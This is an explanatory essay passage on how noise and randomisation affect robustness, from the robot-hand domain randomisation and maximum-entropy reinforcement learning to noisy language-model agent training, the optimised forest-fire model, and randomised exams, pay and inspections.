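They randomised the size and mass of the cube, friction, gravity, the delay before a motor responds and the slack in the joints. They added noise to the policy's observations, some fixed for the whole episode and some new at every step. They also used random neural networks to disturb the simulation, hoping to imitate physical effects that nobody had modelled.

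Choosing a range for each property by hand is slow. Automatic domain randomisation sets the ranges during training, starting from a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. Each property has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. The computer picks one property, fixes it at one of its limits, draws the others at random and tests the policy. After enough tests at that limit, it averages the results and moves the limit outward by a small step if the policy did well, or inward if it did badly. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

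Each policy then had ten trials on the real hand. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 43 flips and rotations.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
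| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The trials also used an unusually hard scramble. If steps fail independently, completing all 43 steps 20% of the time requires a success rate of about 96% per step. The figures date from 2019 and do not show what robot hands can do now.

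The best policy had wider ranges, but it also trained for longer and on more computers, so this table doesn't show how much the ranges alone helped. An easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions, allows a fairer comparison. Two policies trained for about 14 days each, with the same settings except for the ranges. In simulation, the policy with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the policy with manually set ranges averaged only 2.7, while the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The simulated test used the manually set ranges, so it favoured the policy trained on them and didn't predict that policy's failure on the real hand.

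The trained hand also coped with some disturbances that were absent from its training. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), researchers prodded the hand with a stuffed giraffe, tied fingers together and put a rubber glove on it. The policy still managed several flips and rotations each time, but the researchers didn't measure how much its performance dropped.

### Identifying the environment

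The gripper had to use one force for all cubes. A policy with memory can do better by squeezing gently and, if the cube starts to slip, adding force until it holds. This works only because the cube's properties stay the same throughout the episode. If friction changed at random from moment to moment, the policy could not use an early slip to choose its next force.

Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory and found signs that it used this memory to learn about its environment. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer again. They also trained a small network to tell from the contents of the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. This network did little better than guessing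 at the start of a trial but soon passed 80% accuracy.

So the randomness in the simulator did more than blur fine detail. It produced a policy that finds out which environment it is in.

### A good average is not a guarantee

Domain randomisation maximises average performance, so a policy can score well overall and still fail badly in rare cases. Suppose 5% of the simulated cubes are greasy and need 15 newtons, while the rest need between 8 and 12 as before.

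| Force applied | Average score | Score on a greasy cube |
|---|---|---|
| 12 newtons | 47 | −48 |
| 15 newtons | 40 | 40 |

A robot trained for the best average result grips with 12 newtons and drops every greasy cube, while one trained for the worst case grips with 15. Automatic randomisation has the same weakness as training for the average. Because it tests each limit with the other properties drawn at random, a policy can pass every test and still fail when several properties are extreme together. Thirty properties with two limits each have more than a billion combinations of limits.

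Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, make the same distinction between domain randomisation and robust reinforcement learning, which looks for

max over policies of [ min over permitted environments of the average return ]

Solving this problem directly usually means training an adversary alongside the agent. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a simpler, already popular method provides some of the same protection.

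### Rewarding random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent for acting unpredictably. It maximises the average of

sum over steps of [ reward + α × entropy of the policy's choice of action ]

The entropy is the average of log(1/probability of the chosen action). It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.69 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The coefficient α, which is 1 in the proofs, determines how much weight the entropy gets.

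One of Eysenbach and Levine's examples has a single step and two options, worth 2 and 1. An opponent who knows the policy, but can't predict each individual choice, may change these rewards. If the opponent cuts them by c₁ and c₂, where a negative cut is an increase, the permitted changes are those with

e^(c₁) + e^(c₂) ≤ e^ε

where ε is the opponent's budget. With ε = 1, three policies compare as follows:

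| Policy | Average reward, unchanged | Average reward after the worst permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better option | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The better option 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| Each option half the time | 1.50 | 1.19 |

Against the fixed policy, the opponent uses the whole budget on the one option the policy picks. Against the 73% policy, the most damaging change leaves both options worth 1.31. The worst average reward always equals the ordinary average plus the entropy minus ε, so the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, here the 73% one, also has the best worst case. As in matching pennies, randomising protects the policy because the opponent can't predict its choice, but it lowers the reward somewhat when there is no opponent.

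*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible reward functions, maximum-entropy training on some other reward function finds the policy with the best worst-case performance. But the proof builds this other reward function from that same policy, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

### The changes that the theorem covers

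The main theorem concerns changes to the dynamics, which are the probabilities p of reaching each next state s′ after an action a in state s. If the new probabilities are p̃, the distance at one step is

log of the sum, over all actions and next states, of p(s′ | s, a)/p̃(s′ | s, a)

The permitted set contains all new dynamics for which this distance, summed over the episode and averaged over the policy's behaviour in training, is at most ε. When the actions are discrete, ε is at least the policy's entropy summed over the episode, so the guarantee covers a larger set when the policy is more random.

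The measure treats different changes very differently. Take a robot with only one action, which succeeds 90% of the time in training and otherwise leaves the robot where it was:

| Chance of success in the new environment | Distance at that step |
|---|---|
| 90% (unchanged) | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.21 |
| 1% | 4.50 |
| 0% | infinite |

Making an outcome more random uses little or none of the budget, while making a likely outcome rare uses a lot. A new wall that makes a previously possible move impossible is outside the set. Because the limit applies to an average, the opponent can make large changes at a few steps and small ones elsewhere.

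The guarantee has further conditions. It doesn't apply to the reward that the agent trains on. To do well on a positive reward r over an episode of T steps, the agent must train on a pessimistic version:

(1/T) log r + entropy of the next state

The logarithm makes the agent cautious. It prefers a guaranteed reward of 20 to a coin flip between 1 and 100, although the coin flip averages 50.5. The entropy term favours states whose outcomes are already random, and calculating it requires knowledge of the dynamics unless the dynamics are equally random everywhere. The theorem gives a lower bound on performance in the worst permitted environment, but actual performance there may be well above that bound. Eysenbach and Levine don't know how their set of permitted environments relates to the sets used in other work on robust control.

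Their experiments suggest that the benefits extend beyond what the theorem guarantees. They trained one policy with the entropy bonus and one without it to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the other used many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, but only the one trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones.

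### Agents that did better in noise after training without it

In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024, published in conference proceedings in 2025), Bono, Madan and colleagues found many cases in which an agent that would work in a noisy environment did better if it trained without the noise. The name comes from an analogy with a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors, away from the wind.

They wrote small grid versions of three Atari games and made 60 variants, of which 33 were of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differed in their layout, in how the ghosts or the opposing paddle moved, and in the amount of noise. To add noise, the researchers listed every possible state of a game and changed the probability p of moving from one state to another to

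(Np + δ)/(N + sum of all the δ for that state and action)

where N is the number of states. Before each game they drew each δ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). A transition that the rules forbid has p = 0, and this formula can give it a small probability, so the game sometimes jumps to a state that no legal move could reach. Half of the δ values are negative. If the program counts the resulting negative probabilities as zero, such jumps replace about 4% of moves at low noise and 17% at high noise.

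Bono and colleagues then compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in its noise-free version, testing both in the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents. In many Pac-Man variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher, at both noise levels and with two learning algorithms. In Pong and Breakout, they did as well or better. They also did better in some games where the change was more natural, such as ghosts that could teleport. In other variants, the agents trained in the noisy game did better.

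No policy can beat the best possible policy for the noisy game, so the result must come from how well the agents learn in a limited time. Their algorithms keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each move, they shift the estimate 5% of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. Suppose one move is truly worth 1 point more than another, but random jumps make the outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10. The estimates will keep fluctuating, and the agent will rank the two moves wrongly about a third of the time, whereas without the jumps it ranks them correctly. If the jumps are equally likely after either move, they don't affect which is better, so the agent trained without noise has also learned which move is better in the noisy game.

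The researchers attribute these results to differences in exploration. They recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried and calculated the share that only one of the two had tried. This share was usually very small where the agents trained without noise won. It was higher on average where they lost, and an agent can't have learned how to handle a situation it has never encountered.

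The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the advantage of the agents trained without noise. By their definitions, both correlations should be negative, so one of the quantities probably has its sign reversed. A correlation also doesn't show that the difference in exploration caused the difference in scores.

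Nearly all the experiments used games small enough for an agent's learned values to fit in a table. A supplementary test on Pac-Man used a neural network, with 50 agents per condition, and its results agreed with the others. The researchers suggest that robots might also benefit from training in simpler settings, but they didn't test any robots.

### Noise in a walking simulation

In an earlier study, *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained neural-network policies for simulated robots on five tasks and tested them with four kinds of variation. Observation noise disturbs the policy's inputs, and action noise disturbs its outputs. Environment noise randomly changes properties such as wind and friction at every step, whereas a new domain keeps one unfamiliar set of properties for the whole episode.

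They give detailed results for a two-legged walker. Each figure is an average return over 12 policies with 20 test episodes each, with training noise of strength 0.2:

| Variation in the test | Strength | Trained without variation | Trained with the same kind of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Observation noise | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Action noise | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
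| Action noise | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Environment noise | 0.2 | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| Environment noise | 0.4 | 2,529 | 2,660 |
| New domains | 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| New domains | 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with noise clearly helped against observation and action noise, even when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise. The differences for environment noise and new domains are too small to show a clear benefit. The walker's network had no memory, so unlike the robot hand's policy, it couldn't identify its domain from the start of an episode. That may be one reason training on many domains didn't help it.

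Training with variation looked better on average across all five tasks. Policies trained on many domains often became more robust to the other kinds of variation too. An entropy bonus usually helped, as Eysenbach and Levine's analysis would suggest, and a much smaller network often did too. No technique worked for every task and every kind of noise.

Zhao and colleagues' study also supports the claim that sharply tuned models are brittle. They compared seven versions of one learning algorithm and found that those with the highest return in training generally did worse when conditions varied. For the walker, the correlation between training return and performance was −0.76 with observation noise and −0.42 in new domains.

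### Language-model agents with vague users and faulty tools

A language model becomes a software agent when it can call tools, such as a function that looks up an order or changes a booking. Developers usually train such agents with clear requests and tools that always work. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of disturbance to the training. Some simulated users were vague, changed their minds or gave irrelevant details. Some tools returned errors, incomplete results, false information or unnecessary text. The disturbances left the task unchanged, so the agent could still complete it.

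The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, and at most half of them are noisy. Training begins without noise. When the success rate in noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate in clean ones, the program makes the noise more severe and applies it to more attempts.

The method also scores clean and noisy attempts in separate groups. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are noisy, and 80% of the clean ones succeed but only 20% of the noisy ones. In one combined group, every success would score +1. In separate groups, a clean success scores +0.5 and a noisy one +2, so the rarer successes under noise each have more influence on training.

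Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and tested them on customer service, food delivery, shop services and travel. These are average success rates over the six test areas, in per cent:

| Model | Training | Noisy tests | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | Without noise | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | With scheduled noise | 25.9 | 29.9 |
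| 32 billion parameters | None | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| 32 billion parameters | Without noise | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | With scheduled noise | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Training with noise improved both models' results in all six areas, in both clean and noisy tests. Unlike in Mai and Hall's X-ray experiment, the clean and noisy scores both rose as the gap between them narrowed. Chen and colleagues think that noise acts like harder practice, because the agent has to recover from errors and resolve ambiguities. In noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for the one trained without it, and wrote answers about twice as long.

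They then removed parts of the method and retested the smaller model on food delivery:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| No schedule, noise at a fixed level | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Putting noise in every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. The schedule mattered much less. If each condition had 400 attempts, which is consistent with the scores, there were six fewer successes without the schedule in the noisy test and three fewer in the clean one, which could easily be chance.

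The noisy tests come from a benchmark that several of the same researchers helped create. Like the training, it includes vague users and faulty tools. The results are therefore good evidence for training agents on the kinds of problems they will meet, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems. The false tool results also weren't chosen to do the most harm, so the study doesn't measure resistance to an attacker.

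### When noise in training helps an agent

The conflicting results make more sense once the noise is compared with what the agent will face. The hand-set ranges in the robot experiment had worked before, when a policy trained with them averaged 18.8 successes on the block task. After OpenAI changed both the robot and the simulator, the same policy averaged 4.0. A new policy trained with the old ranges averaged 2.7, which Akkaya and colleagues attribute to not having retuned the ranges for the new hardware. Random variation had made the policy robust to the differences people chose to include in training, but the new robot differed in other ways.

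Training with too little or too much noise can fail. When Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger shifts. But Zhao and colleagues found that noisy observations could stop some policies from learning their task, much as noise in every attempt did for the language-model agent.

The right amount of noise can depend on how far training has progressed. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on the block task with wide randomisation ranges from the start. These policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened as it improved, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning further. This fits the Indoor-Training Effect, since automatic randomisation also begins with a single environment and adds variation once the policy can handle it. Bono and colleagues didn't test whether adding noise later would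 have helped their agents even more.

Noise also changes what an agent tries. Random jumps in a game can hide which action led to a good result, while an entropy bonus encourages the agent to look for several ways to succeed. Unlike noise added equally everywhere, the bonus lets the agent act predictably where a mistake would be serious. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine's agent kept to a narrow path past heavily penalised areas and varied its route only after it had passed them. This variation often took it around an obstacle that the researchers added later. A standard policy with ordinary noise added could also get around the obstacle, but only by going through the penalised areas.

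## Beyond machine learning: a simulated forest, unannounced exams and dreaming

Hard optimisation can make a system brittle even if it learns nothing from data. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle show this with a simulated forest whose designer knows exactly how likely a fire is to start at each point. They use "highly optimized tolerance" (HOT) to describe the state of a system that engineers or natural selection have tuned for high output despite a particular hazard. Such a system handles that hazard very well but is extremely sensitive to other hazards and to small design flaws.

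### A forest planted for the expected sparks

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds one tree. A single spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees; otherwise nothing burns. The yield is the share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

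Suppose someone plants the trees at random. At low densities they form small, separate clusters, so a fire does little damage and planting more trees raises the yield. Once trees fill more than about 59% of a large grid, one cluster spans the whole forest. At a density of 80%, the spark hits a tree 80% of the time and then burns nearly everything, which leaves an average yield of about 0.16. Random planting gives its highest yield, roughly 0.59, right at the threshold.

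Carlson and Doyle then had a computer plant the trees one at a time, each at the site that gave the highest expected yield. Most of the sparks fell near one corner. Along one side of the grid, the chance of a spark dropped by a factor of about 440,000 from one end to the other, and along the other side it dropped much further. The resulting forest had a yield above 0.9 and consisted of compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, which are lines of empty sites. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

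This forest does badly when the sparks fall elsewhere. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks land evenly on a forest optimised for a bell-shaped distribution, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, so large fires become the most common kind. A flaw as small as a single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire through to the next patch. In a random forest, the average yield is the same wherever the sparks tend to fall, and one extra tree rarely makes a difference, but even the best yield is far below that of the optimised forest.

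### The price of caution

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive a formula for the best patch sizes. They assume that a firebreak uses up land in proportion to its length. If p is the density of sparks at some point and c is a constant that reflects the cost of firebreaks, the patch around that point should have the area

s = (c/p)^(2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should therefore be 100 times larger. In a forest with a total area of 1, where 999 out of 1,000 sparks fall in one half, the formula with c = 0.00025 gives 200 small patches in the busy half and only two in the quiet half. The table compares this layout with two others that use the same total length of firebreak.

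| Layout | Largest possible fire | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yield: 200 patches in the busy half, 2 in the quiet half | 25% | 0.27% | 12.6% |
| More cautious: 184 and 4 | 12.5% | 0.28% | 6.4% |
| 121 equal patches | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% |

The first layout loses a third as much as equal patches when the sparks fall as expected, but 15 times as much when the sparks fall evenly. A gap in the firebreak between its two large patches would let a fire burn half the forest.

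Newman and colleagues object to maximising the yield even if the forecast of sparks is right and the firebreaks are perfect, because the highest average yield comes with an occasional disaster. A gambler faces the same problem with a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Staking everything on each bet gives the highest average winnings, but after ten bets the gambler has a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

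They therefore replace the yield with a utility that penalises large losses more than proportionally. For a fire that burns a share s of the forest, the utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

With α = 1, this gives the same layout as before. Lower values produce more cautious layouts, and when α is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. In simulations on a 128-by-128 grid, the mean yield fell from 0.904 at α = 1 to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5, while fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared.

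Caution lowers yield only slightly here because yield changes very little near its maximum. In the example above, splitting each of the two quiet patches in half cuts the largest fire from 25% to 12.5% of the forest and raises the average loss by only about 0.01 percentage points. Newman and colleagues conjecture that cautious layouts also cope better with unexpected sparks and gaps in firebreaks. The example is consistent with this, but they didn't simulate either problem, and they warn that caution could lower yield more in other models.

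The forest model is an illustration, and Carlson and Doyle say it has little to do with managing real forests. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer with each tenfold increase in that size. The measurements they cite for real forest fires imply a factor of only about three.

None of the improvements in the table comes from noise. Equal patches are the best layout for a designer who expects sparks anywhere, much as the gripper trained on many cubes applied a force that suited all of them. Random planting also makes the forest insensitive to where the sparks fall, but it does so by giving up the firebreaks.

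### Proposals to randomise institutions

Sohl-Dickstein applies his argument about noise and overfitting to institutions. He suggests that teachers hold quizzes at random times, so that students try to understand the material instead of cramming. Selective schools and employers could rank their candidates and then make offers by lottery, with better odds for higher ranks. Stock exchanges could randomly shift when they process each trade, typically by about a second. On polling day, officials could choose the voting system at random or change the weight of each district's votes, so that candidates can't tailor their campaigns to quirks of the rules. He says that not all of these ideas are necessarily good.

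His admissions lottery makes the chance of an offer proportional to 1/(T + rank), where T is the approximate number of top candidates. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places and T is 20. Under ordinary selection, moving from 21st to 20th place raises a candidate's chance from 0 to 100%. In the lottery, it raises the chance from 27.5% to 28.2%, so candidates have little reason to spend months polishing an application to gain one place. But the top-ranked candidate gets an offer only 54% of the time, and only about eight of the 20 offers go to the top 20 candidates. If the ranking overrates polished applications, they still have an advantage in the lottery, though a smaller one.

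Random trading times reduce the value of small advantages in the same way. If two orders each get an independent random shift with a standard deviation of one second, a trader who is a millisecond faster goes first only 50.03% of the time. The trader might get around this by splitting the order into 100 pieces, because the earliest would typically go through about 2.5 seconds ahead of the average. An exchange would have to prevent such repeated attempts, as a randomised classifier does.

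A more basic problem with the voting proposal is that the random choice of rules could decide a close election, and the losers might not accept the result.

### When a secret exam reduces effort

Economists have studied when it helps to keep a test secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares tests to speed checks. If the police announce which road they will watch, drivers slow down there and nowhere else. If the police keep the location secret, every driver faces a small risk on every road, which may be enough to slow everyone down or too small to slow anyone.

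Suppose a course has ten topics, and each takes a student 1 unit of effort to study. The exam covers three of them, and knowing a topic on the exam is worth v. If the teacher announces the three topics, the student studies only those three, provided v is greater than 1. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a 30% chance of being on the exam, so studying it is worth 0.3v on average. The student then studies all ten topics if v is greater than 3.33 and none if it is less.

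The teacher could also publish a shortlist of five topics and draw the three from it. Each topic on the list then has a 60% chance of coming up, so it is worth studying if v is greater than 1.67.

| Value of knowing an examined topic (v) | Topics studied, exam announced | Topics studied, shortlist of five | Topics studied, exam secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

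Secrecy more than triples the number of topics the student learns at v = 4, but at v = 2 it leads the student to make no effort, and the shortlist works best. The secret exam would also work at v = 2 if it covered six topics instead of three, but longer exams take more time to set and mark.

Students also differ in how much effort they need to learn a topic. With v = 2, a student who needs only 0.5 units of effort per topic would study all ten for the secret exam, because each is worth 0.6 on average. This fits Lazear's conclusion that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard. A secret exam could widen the gap between those students and the rest of the class.

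The same arithmetic applies to Sohl-Dickstein's random quizzes. If a teacher holds three surprise quizzes in ten weeks and being ready in any given week takes 1 unit of effort, a student prepares every week when v, the benefit of being ready for a quiz, is greater than 3.33 units and never when it is less.

Adding noise to the marks would not have this effect. Suppose the teacher announces the three topics and then adds a random number to each student's mark. The marks become less accurate, but knowing an examined topic still raises a student's mark by v on average, so a student who cares about their average mark studies the same three topics.

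### Pay rules that workers cannot predict

Employers and regulators have the same problem when they reward only what they can measure. American law schools, for example, have cut full-time enrollment to raise the median test scores that count in a published ranking. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of using secrecy against such gaming back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that hiding the content of civil service tests would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" of the syllabus.

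Ederer and colleagues model a worker who finds one of two tasks easier. The employer wants a balance of both but doesn't know which one is easier. Pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each task. They prove that if the employer announces the rates, no choice of contracts gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

The alternative is to commit to two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which one applies. Suppose a worker has ten hours, and the coin decides which task pays £10 an hour while the other pays nothing. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either £100 or nothing, while spending five on each earns £50 for certain. Both choices average £50, so a worker has a reason to divide the hours only if they dislike risk. A worker who doesn't mind risk will still choose the easier task.

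That dislike of risk also makes secrecy expensive, because the employer has to pay the worker more to accept the remaining risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced contract is better than secrecy if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk enough, or if balance isn't important enough to the employer. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a small risk is then enough to produce balanced work. In some extreme cases the employer does as well as if the worker had no private information.

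The model also includes ordinary noise, meaning random errors in measuring performance. When the employer announces the rates, these errors don't change how the worker divides the effort, but only make pay riskier and therefore more expensive. Keeping the rule secret becomes more attractive as the errors get smaller. So an employer who wants to prevent gaming should hide which measure will count but make each measurement as accurate as possible.

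The comparison leaves out more complicated contracts. An employer might not need a coin toss if the pay formula directly rewarded balance, though Ederer and colleagues note that such formulas can be hard to design and explain.

### Random inspections

Inspectors usually visit American nursing homes unannounced, but often on a fairly regular schedule. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* finds that homes reduce their effort after a visit, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. The study estimates that unpredictability produces as much extra effort as 10% more inspections would. That effect is modest, though useful if inspections are expensive, and the estimate comes from a model fitted to these data, not from an experiment that changed the schedule.

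*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, while others moved it among three locations. Moving the checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and the researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and responded.

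Moving a checkpoint makes it harder to predict, but it also covers more roads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of surprise. Banerjee (2017), in the registry entry for *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, reports that the best policy would place half the checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. As in the forest, protecting only the places where trouble is most likely leaves the others exposed, and here drivers can choose to use the unprotected roads. They may also change when they drive. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a review of the trial by a crime-policy research centre, notes signs that daytime accidents rose in the areas with moving checkpoints.

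In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied how inspectors in Chile audited vendors selling illegal fish, and sent undercover shoppers to check on the vendors every day. Predictable audits worked less well. So did very frequent audits, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes and avoid fines. The exam example leaves out this effect, because a student who faces more questions can only study more. A vendor who sees more inspections also learns more about how inspectors work, as an attacker learns about a classifier from repeated queries.

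Like unpredictable audits, a campaign to inform consumers was effective. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) report that it achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best audit scheme and was easier to run. The government chose to expand the campaign.

### Dreams as noise in training

Students, vendors and drivers change their behaviour because they expect a test. A sleeping brain does not expect one, so if the randomness of dreams is useful, it has to work as noise does in training, by making the learner depend less on the details of its examples. *The Overfitted Brain* (Hoel, 2020) proposes that dreams evolved for this purpose.

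An animal's days are much alike, so its brain may fit them too closely. Hoel argues that random activity in the higher levels of the brain produces distorted experiences during sleep, and that learning from these keeps the brain from just memorising the day. He matches three features of dreams to methods in machine learning. Dreams contain less detail than waking life, as if dropout had removed some of the input. They are strange, like the varied simulators used in domain randomisation. They also take the form of stories, which he compares to training data from a generative model, because people understand the world through stories. He thinks this training has to happen during sleep, because an animal that saw distorted input while awake might not survive.

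The evidence is indirect. Long sessions of a repetitive new task, such as the video game Tetris, reliably make people dream about it, even patients with amnesia. The dreams rarely replay actual games. Hoel infers that the brain has overfitted to the task and is trying to correct this, but the experiments didn't measure overfitting. The theory that dreams help store new memories also predicts dreams about a recent task, although it explains their strangeness less well.

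Hoel also cites a 2002 study in which people who practised a visual task for too long got worse at it. Sleep restored their performance, but time alone did not. Overfitting could cause this, but so could fatigue in the part of the visual system that the task uses. In another experiment, a night's sleep did little for people's memory of word pairs but made it more resistant to interference from competing pairs. Hoel takes this as a sign that sleep helps generalisation more than memorisation, but it could also mean that sleep makes memories more stable.

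Both results concern sleep as a whole, and sleep does things besides producing dreams, such as clearing waste from the brain. A direct test would prevent dreaming without disturbing the rest of sleep, then check whether animals or people still remember what they practised but apply it less well to new cases. Hoel lists such experiments as future work. He also suggests showing sleep-deprived people artificial dreams, on video or in virtual reality, to see whether these delay some of the mental effects of lost sleep.

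The comparison with machine learning is also incomplete, because a noisy training photograph keeps its correct label, while a dream comes with no correct answer. Hoel raises a similar objection to the theory that the brain strengthens memories by replaying them during sleep, since replay without access to the real events could introduce errors. His own hypothesis needs an explanation of how the brain learns something true from events that never happened. He points to artificial networks that learn from input they generate themselves, but accepts that the best-known method of this kind relies on assumptions that don't hold for real brains.
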